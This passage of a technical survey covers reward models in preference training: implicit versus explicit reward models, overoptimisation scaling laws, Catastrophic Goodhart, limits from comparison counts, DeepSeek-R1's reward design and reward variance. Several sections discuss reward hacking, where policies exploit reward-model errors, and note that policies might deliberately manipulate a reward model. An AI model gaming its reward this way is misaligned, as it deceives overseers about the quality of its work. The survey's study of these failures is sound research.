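The team also looked for tasks where judging an answer should be no easier than producing one, so online training should have no advantage. The first task was to summarise each post in at most two words. If an answer were a single token, a policy could be computed from the scores, with no later tokens to account for. GPT-4o provided the comparisons. On 6,000 posts, offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further round of online training raised it only to 23.2%.

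The other task used ROUGE-L instead of preferences, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. The reward model isn't given the reference, so to judge perfectly it would have to predict the reference for every post. A policy that could do this could write the reference itself. Online training changed the ROUGE-L score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358.

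Both results agree with the explanation, but other explanations predict them too. The policy wrote its 25 samples at a temperature of 0.1, so it nearly always picked its most probable tokens. Many of the two-word summaries were probably identical, which would leave the reward model little to rank. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model that can't see the reference may be inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model should be of little use under any explanation. Measuring ranking accuracy on the two tasks would help to decide between these possibilities.

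### A perfect judge that cannot produce an answer

DPO offers another way to test the explanation, because a policy trained with DPO can also serve as a judge. Its *implicit* reward for an answer is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

so an answer scores highly if training has made it more probable. An *explicit* reward model is the usual kind, with a separate head. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit reward models gave more probability to the choices in held-out comparisons. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this likelihood was 0.593 for the explicit version and 0.526 for the implicit one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They think the implicit version does worse because it has to learn something as complicated as a policy. However, they trained the explicit models with a learning rate ten times as high. This could account for some of the difference,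 because the implicit reward starts at zero for every answer and its predictions stay close to 50% until the policy has changed.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* argues that an implicit reward model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to produce correct ones. To score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one, training need not raise the probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the initial policy produces a correct answer with probability $10^{-20}$, the trained policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still produce a correct answer with a probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-16}$.

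The paper tests this by training explicit and implicit reward models, both based on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other routes. On new networks, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit ones 98.0%. But when asked to write a route themselves, the implicit models did not produce a single correct cycle, even for networks in the training set.

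This undermines one piece of evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, since the implicit judge learned just as well from the same data on a task with an extreme generation-verification gap. But it doesn't refute the whole explanation, which is mainly about why offline training gives worse policies. A model that recognises nearly every correct route but can't write one clearly has such a gap, and the paper accepts that these gaps may explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than those trained against a separate reward model.

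The example also shows that even a judge that always ranks correct answers above wrong ones may not help a policy improve. If the policy never writes a correct cycle, the judge has only wrong answers to compare, and its rankings would not teach the policy to find a correct one.

### New wording and new subjects

The paper instead blames the reliance of implicit reward models on superficial wording. To see where this reliance comes from, suppose training changes only the last layer of the network. One training step on a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ then changes the explicit score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

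$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the list of features that the network computes for a prompt and answer, $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number. The score rises if the new answer's features are more like those of the preferred answer than those of the rejected one. The words matter only through these features, which usually reflect meaning.

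An implicit reward also depends on the probability of each word, and the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one. If training makes "yes" more probable as the first word of an answer, it must make other words less probable, possibly including "certainly". Training can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one. The paper proves that, for one-word answers and fixed features, an implicit reward model gets exactly 50% accuracy on words that did not occur in its training answers, while an explicit one can do much better if the features are good.

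A small experiment confirms the effect. The researchers wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models ranked almost all of them backwards, with an accuracy of about 2%.

The researchers then trained reward models from six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either general chat or mathematics. They tested ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, reworded answers, and new subjects. For the reward models trained on chat, they paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish, and used mathematics and code as the new subjects.

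| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chat | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did better than the implicit ones on new wording, but not on new subjects. Those trained on chat scored 10 points lower than the implicit ones on mathematics and code. Those trained on mathematics ranked nearly all mathematical answers correctly but were no better than chance on chat and code. These results are evidence against any general claim that a judge extrapolates further because it doesn't have to produce answers.

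When a policy improves on the same kinds of prompts, its answers change in wording and content but usually not in subject, so the tests with new wording are more relevant to a static reward model. Explicit reward models did better on these tests, although their accuracy on chat still fell by nearly 9 points. Paraphrases also don't include the new errors that a policy may learn to make.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models in five settings. In three, they trained the models on one dataset of human or AI preferences and tested them on five others. In the other two, they changed only the prompts or only the answers. In the first three settings, the explicit model was better in 52.4% of comparisons on held-out data from the training distribution, and in 95.2% on the other datasets.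 The explicit models also lost accuracy on the other datasets. Across all five settings, the paper reports that the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Lin and colleagues' result on shifted data seems to be the opposite of the table's result on new subjects, perhaps because the tests differ. Lin and colleagues' datasets cover chat, web questions and summaries, where much of the shift may be in the style of the answers, whereas mathematics and code have to be judged on different grounds. Knowing only that there is a distribution shift isn't enough to predict which kind of judge will do better.

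Both kinds of reward model were also used to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy over two rounds. Ordinary DPO had brought the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval to 10.1%. The explicit reward model raised it to 13.6% in the first round and 13.9% in the second, and the implicit one raised it to 11.0% and then 11.1%. The explicit model, which was the more robust of the two, produced the better policy, but with either model nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The experiment doesn't show whether the rankings had become worse by the second round or the policy had reached some other limit.

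All these tests compare two kinds of judge rather than a judge and a policy, so they can't show that judging answers extrapolates further than producing them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that either extrapolates very well, given how often policies learn to exploit reward models.

### Small judges and easy problems

If judging is simpler than producing, a small reward model should be able to judge a much larger policy. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion did nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion. For a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, larger reward models were not noticeably better.

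The team takes this as evidence that a simple function is enough to judge summaries. It could also mean that reward models of every size had learned all they could from the same noisy human comparisons. The test also involves little optimisation, since choosing the best of 25 answers moves at most 2.3 nats from the policy that wrote them. A small reward model may do well at this distance and still be easier to exploit than a larger one in a long training run.

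Lin and colleagues trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then had them rank answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from a version that had gone through several rounds of preference training with DPO. They treated GPT-4's preferences as correct. The explicit reward model again beat the implicit one. This test resembles using a static reward model as the policy improves, but neither Llama model had learned from these reward models' scores, so neither had been trained to exploit their mistakes.

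A judge can also be weak because its training covered only easy problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studies this case on mathematics problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5, assuming that people can reliably judge only the easy ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, by contrast, a weak model's unreliable labels train a stronger one. The researchers trained a judge on problems from Levels 1 to 3, then had it score the steps of solutions to harder problems. They used the scores to choose between solutions or as rewards for reinforcement learning. With human supervision only on the easy problems, the resulting policy could outperform policies trained on all five levels, whether by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

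This is the best evidence here that a judge can be useful beyond the problems it was trained on. The likely reason is that hard solutions often consist of steps that also occur in easy ones, and the judge scores each step separately. But those scores also identify which step went wrong, which final-answer rewards do not. Some of the gain over final-answer rewards may come from this more detailed feedback, and that part would remain even if the judge were no more accurate on hard problems than a final-answer check. A stricter test would use hard problems that need a method absent from Levels 1 to 3, or essays or advice, which can be poor even when every step is sound.

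## How much optimisation a ranking can bear

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour the answers with the highest scores. A held-out test mostly contains ordinary answers, so a reward model can do very well on it and still give its highest scores to the wrong answers.

### Accurate on most pairs, wrong about the winner

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that no reward model does better at best-of-n than one that ranks every answer correctly. When a reward model makes mistakes, which answers they affect can matter more than how many mistakes there are.

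In a made-up example, the true rewards of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares four reward models, each of which picks the answer it scores highest out of $n$. One scores every answer exactly. Another adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The remaining two score 999 answers in 1,000 exactly but add 20 points to the other one. The overrated answers are of ordinary quality for one of these two models and have an average true reward of −2 for the other. The last four columns show the average true reward of the chosen answer.

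| Errors in the scores | Ranking accuracy | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| Noise on every answer | 75% | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.72 |
| 20 extra points for 1 in 1,000, ordinary quality | 99.9% | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| 20 extra points for 1 in 1,000, poor quality | 99.8% | 1.50 | 2.08 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, in which case an overrated answer wins. The reward model with 99.9% accuracy does worse than the one with 75% at this number of samples. Average error would not reveal the problem either, because the mean squared error is 1.0 for the noisy scores and only 0.4 for the scores with rare mistakes.

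*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the reward any selection method can obtain using an imperfect reward model is limited by that model's mean squared error and by how well the initial policy covers good answers. Best-of-$n$ can reach this limit if coverage meets a strict condition and $n$ is well chosen, but it gets worse if $n$ grows too large. The paper also proposes a more pessimistic method that accounts for the reward model's uncertainty and does not get worse with more samples. Part of the damage in the last two rows therefore comes from always choosing the highest-scoring answer.

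### Random noise and extreme errors

The noisy reward model has the lowest accuracy in the table, but more samples always help it. Gao and colleagues derive the reason. If the true reward $r^*$ and the noise $e$ are independent and normal, each with an average of zero, the expected true reward of an answer with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\; r.$$

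When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.58 and an average true reward of 2.29, and both averages keep rising as the number of answers, $n$, increases.

Even so, this reward model is bad at ranking the best answers. Its top-scoring answer out of 1,000 is truly better than the runner-up only about 58% of the time, whereas it picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. As with other close pairs, choosing the wrong answer lowers the true reward only slightly, so a drop in accuracy among the best answers is not enough to make the true reward fall.

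In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. They conclude that either the noise is not of this kind or the errors are not just noise. They think the second is more likely, and expect the main cause is that the policy's answers leave the reward model's training distribution, where its scores are less closely related to the gold reward. Errors of this kind grow as the policy moves further from its starting point.

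Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine the other possibility. They call an error $X$ heavy-tailed if very large values are more common than any exponential curve would allow, that is, if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

A KL penalty offers little protection against rare but very large scoring errors. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one answer in a million a score of 1,000, and the policy learns to give such answers 1% of the time. Its average score rises by about 10, but its KL divergence from the initial policy is only 0.08 nats. If those answers are of average quality, the true reward has not risen. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no divergence from the initial policy, yet are no better than it. If the errors and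 the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Independent errors can cancel the gain from selection, but they can't lower the true reward below its starting point, because a better answer is still at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. The policy can become worse than it was at the start only if the reward model overrates bad answers in particular, as in the last row of the table.

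To see which kind of error real reward models make, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave 16,000 answers from a Llama 2 chat model. The scores were roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and an average score only about 0.02 higher. This suggests that rare, enormous errors were not the main danger for this reward model, although light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed. The harmless case also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think those of real reward models are not.

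### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the fall with their gold model. In the main experiments, they trained reward models of different sizes on 90,000 comparisons and optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each one, without a KL penalty. They set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero and scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1. They then looked for a formula that gives the gold reward $R$ from the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$. Two formulas fitted well:

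$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $b$ to answers outside the training distribution.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so

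$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right).$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 standard deviations, at a distance of 2.5. This is a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. The gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. The gain in the reinforcement learning formula falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

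The peak for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the reward model's quality because it depends exponentially on $a/b$. With $a/b = 3$, the peak is at 55 nats, and reducing $b$ by 10% moves it to 106 nats. A modest improvement in the reward model may therefore allow much longer training, but a small error in estimating $b$ makes any prediction of the safe limit unreliable.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to describe their data and did not derive them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. They tried versions without this problem, but one extrapolated much worse and the others needed an extra constant.

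The curves average over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can be erratic. The table shows the answers that best-of-n chose for one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a reward model of only 12 million parameters.

| Samples | Chosen answer | Reward-model score | Gold reward |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
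| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model ranked the right answer first among 10 samples, but not when there were more. The gold model also scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, so the highest gold reward in this table is for a wrong answer. This is a small example of the weakness of using one reward model to check another.

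### Larger reward models and more comparisons

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for reward models of every size, while $b$ fell steadily as the reward model grew. So larger reward models gave about the same initial improvement per unit of distance, but the policy could be optimised further against them before its performance declined.

More comparisons also helped, though their effect on $a$ and $b$ was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped: on 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a clearly higher gold reward after optimisation.

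The team suspected that reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. But the reward models they compared differed widely in loss, and some had learned almost nothing. Validation loss is much less useful for choosing between similar reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares several with 44 million parameters each. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Accuracy has the same limitation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of varying quality.

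Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters to test whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's weaknesses sooner, as Millidge feared. The larger policy started at a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same. The better starting policy did not make the reward model fail earlier, which is reassuring for the optimists. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

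The human evaluations in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* support the idea that better measures of quality withstand more optimisation. The paper used best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples to optimise either a learned reward model or ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Optimising the reward models gave significantly better summaries, and quality seemed to decline much sooner under ROUGE.

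### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given divergence, penalising divergence raised the reward-model score but did not measurably increase gold reward, although such a penalty should help if errors grow with divergence. They tried several penalty strengths with a reward model and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early.

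On this evidence, a KL penalty limits how much a reward model's errors matter but doesn't help the policy find better answers at the same KL distance. The team cautions that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Ackermann and colleagues raised the win rate by resetting the penalty's reference point, which also suggests that how the penalty is applied can matter.

### A similar curve without a separate reward model

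DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, so no separate reward model has to score unfamiliar answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation still occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

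As the policies moved further from the initial policy, their win rates mostly rose and then fell. With weak constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies often did best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of the first pass. The smallest policies overoptimised most easily, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the same form as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't show which formula is right.

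Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers, and in the data A beat B in one comparison and B beat A in another. If the initial policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy also does. A policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and the remaining 98% to C, an answer that nobody judged. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

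Length accounts for part of the problem. The smaller policies' implicit rewards depended more on length than the larger policies' did. But correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

These results make the curve a poor test of why a reward model fails. During DPO training, the policy doesn't write answers for a separate judge to score, so it can't be searching for answers that the judge overrates. The win rate still rises and falls in much the same way. The accuracy of the implicit reward also had no visible relation to the win rate among policies of the same size.

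### A limit set by the number of comparisons

The laws of Gao and colleagues don't show how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad and colleagues derive such a limit from a simple model. There is a large collection of possible answers, each with an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The comparisons cover $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from an initial policy that knows nothing about them. Its average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

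$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The divergence $K$ limits the gain however good the comparisons are. The proof shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why the gain initially grows like the square root of $K$.

The limit from $M$ arises because the comparisons include at most $2M$ different answers, of which $2pM$ suit the prompt on average. The policy can do no better than choose the best of these, and the expected maximum of $m$ independent rewards is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. The extra 1 in the formula allows for an average answer when none of the compared answers is suitable.

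With 300,000 comparisons and an assumed $p$ of 0.001, $2pM$ is 600 and $\log 601$ is 6.4. The limit rises with divergence up to 6.4 nats, then stays at about $3.6\sigma$. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to about $3.8\sigma$, and doubling the limit would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit. This requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which in the example would take 8 million comparisons. With 300,000, the limit of $3.6\sigma$ still holds, but this result doesn't guarantee that any policy can get close to it. Noisy labels don't change the limit, only how close a policy can come to it.

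They recommend a divergence budget close to $\log(pM)$ and warn that a larger one risks overoptimisation. But the formula is an upper bound and doesn't imply that true reward will fall. In the proof that policies can approach this bound, each answer's score is its exact expected reward given the comparisons. Raising the average score then raises the expected true reward by the same amount, so further optimisation does no harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must come from scores that differ from this expected reward.

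The budget is also hard to apply because nobody knows $p$. If $p$ were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the limit would be 11 nats instead of 6.4. A budget that suits best-of-n may also be too small for reinforcement learning, which needs more divergence for the same gain.

### The assumption about answers nobody compared

The proof assumes that the comparisons reveal nothing about answers they don't include, so the expected reward of each such answer is the average. Optimists dispute this assumption because they expect a reward model to learn from some answers what makes others good. Aouad and colleagues partly account for generalisation by describing $p$ as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. But a fixed probability that an old answer suits a new prompt can't represent a reward model that recognises a good answer it has never seen. The limit therefore can't show that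 reward models fail on new answers, because the proof assumes that reward models learn nothing about those answers.

The experiments used real reward models, which can generalise. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each reward model achieved at any $n$.

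They fitted four formulas, each with two adjustable constants, to these peaks. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation between reward models that a formula accounts for. About a third of the comparisons had a different winner with noisy labels than with exact ones.

| Reward model and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
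| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, the predicted formula had an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 for all three reward model sizes. It also held when the ideal KL-penalised policy, approximated by reweighting the sampled answers, replaced best-of-n.

The fits are convincing evidence that each further comparison adds less than the one before, but weaker evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost linear in $\log M$, so the two formulas are hard to tell apart. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well as the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$, but the predicted formula fitted significantly better for the two larger ones with exact labels.

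The results also don't test the law's predictions about how the gold reward depends on $K$ or how fast it falls after the peak, because each fit uses only the peaks of ten reward models. A good fit is also weak evidence about $p$ or the exact height of the limit, because the constants are adjustable.

Adding comparisons on other prompts made the reward models better at choosing answers to the test prompts, which were all new, so the gains had to come from generalisation. This is some evidence for the ability that the proof leaves out. The generalisation was limited, because the same unchanged Qwen3 model wrote both the training and the test answers, and the largest best-of-n selection moved only about 8 nats from that model.

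### How DeepSeek used preference rewards

Developers can also limit the damage by using a reward model only briefly. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. The team found that more steps with these rewards might lead to reward hacking, where a policy gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward.

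For mathematics, programming and logic, the team scored answers with rules, such as comparing the final answer with a known solution or running a program against test cases. It did not use neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take more computing power and complicate the process. The team trained an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps.

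The reward model for helpfulness had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, with an added head for the score. The team trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged four times each. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality and kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. Despite these precautions, in one training run the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined.

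DeepSeek attributes this decline to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. The result fits that explanation, but programming contests don't measure whether the reward model still ranked ordinary chat answers correctly. The reward model's training data contained no reasoning questions, and it scored only the final summary that users see, not the reasoning before it. A policy could become more helpful in conversation and worse at programming even if the reward model ranked every pair of chat answers correctly.

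## Whether a correct ranking is enough to improve the policy

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but most reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. A reward model can therefore order every pair correctly and still be nearly useless for training if it gives all the policy's answers almost the same score.

### The same order with a different spread

Suppose a policy chooses between three answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Both rank every pair correctly. In policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, a policy with a separate logit for each answer (the number that determines its probability) changes that logit at the rate

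$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers. The rates are $-0.33$, 0 and $0.33$ for the first reward model, and a hundredth of that for the second, so training with the second takes 100 times as long to reach the same policy. With a KL penalty, waiting longer doesn't help. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the first reward model gives the third answer a probability of 99.995%. Under the second, it gives that answer only 36.7%.

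*Reward variance* measures how widely the scores spread over the answers the current policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The reward variance is 0.67 for the first reward model and 0.000067 for the second. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Researchers already knew that low variance makes the gradient small. The paper shows that it makes the higher derivatives small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts.

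In the example, the variance falls by a factor of 10,000, which raises this lower limit by a factor of about 22. For policies with a separate logit for each answer, the paper proves a stronger lower limit, proportional to $V^{-1/2}$, which rises by the full factor of 100.

A reward model with perfect accuracy can still make training arbitrarily slow, because its scores can all lie in an arbitrarily small interval. Another reward model can give one excellent answer a high score and rank all the others backwards. With a million possible answers, its accuracy would be 0.0002%, yet the policy would quickly learn to give the excellent answer, provided that it initially wrote that answer often enough. These are extreme constructions, and the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models tend to have low variance.

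### Methods that rescale the scores

Multiplying the second reward model's scores by 100 would make it identical to the first. But in practice, developers estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers. When the variance is low, sampling noise may dominate this estimate, and multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise. The researchers tried such scaling in preliminary experiments, and it did not change the overall pattern.

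GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and rescales their scores within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

Both reward models in the example then give the three answers $-1.22$, 0 and $1.22$, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-as-a-Tutor* that the absolute scale of a judge's scores doesn't affect learning under GRPO. DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model uses only the order. The argument about slow training therefore applies much less to these methods than to RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other sampled answers but doesn't divide by the spread of the scores.

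However, rescaling also amplifies small errors in the scores. If three answers are equally good but their scores differ by 0.01 because of such errors, GRPO pushes the policy as hard as if the scores differed by 1. Rescaling therefore helps only if the reward model still ranks answers correctly when their scores are very close.

### Seven rewards for one policy

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They also trained five reward models on gold labels, varying the share of prompts for which the compared answers came from the initial policy instead of from UltraFeedback. To make a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance, they multiplied the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts.

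| Reward used for training | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy (UltraFeedback) | Reward variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% on-policy comparisons | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

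(All figures are for the initial policy.)

The shrunken gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For about the first of three passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward model and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models reached the same gold reward with less KL divergence.

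The normalisation explains part of this result. The team divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts and answers, so the variance in the table is roughly the share of total variance that lies between answers to the same prompt. For the gold reward, this share is about a quarter. The rest is variation between prompts, which can't help a policy choose an answer but does shrink the score gaps between answers to the same prompt when the scores are normalised. The team repeated one experiment, normalising by the spread within prompts instead, and reports that the link between variance and training speed remained.

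Across the six reward models other than the full gold reward, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. One of the six was designed to be accurate and slow, which helps to explain the negative correlation. In four variations with Pythia-1B, variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in gold reward, but 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in the reward model's own score. Variance evidently predicts how fast a policy raises its reward model score better than it predicts how much the policy's answers improve.

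### When a wrong score speeds up training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give another reason why an imperfect reward can work better than the true one. A policy gradient changes the logits of common answers more than those of rare ones, so a common, mediocre answer can gain probability while a rare, excellent one loses it.

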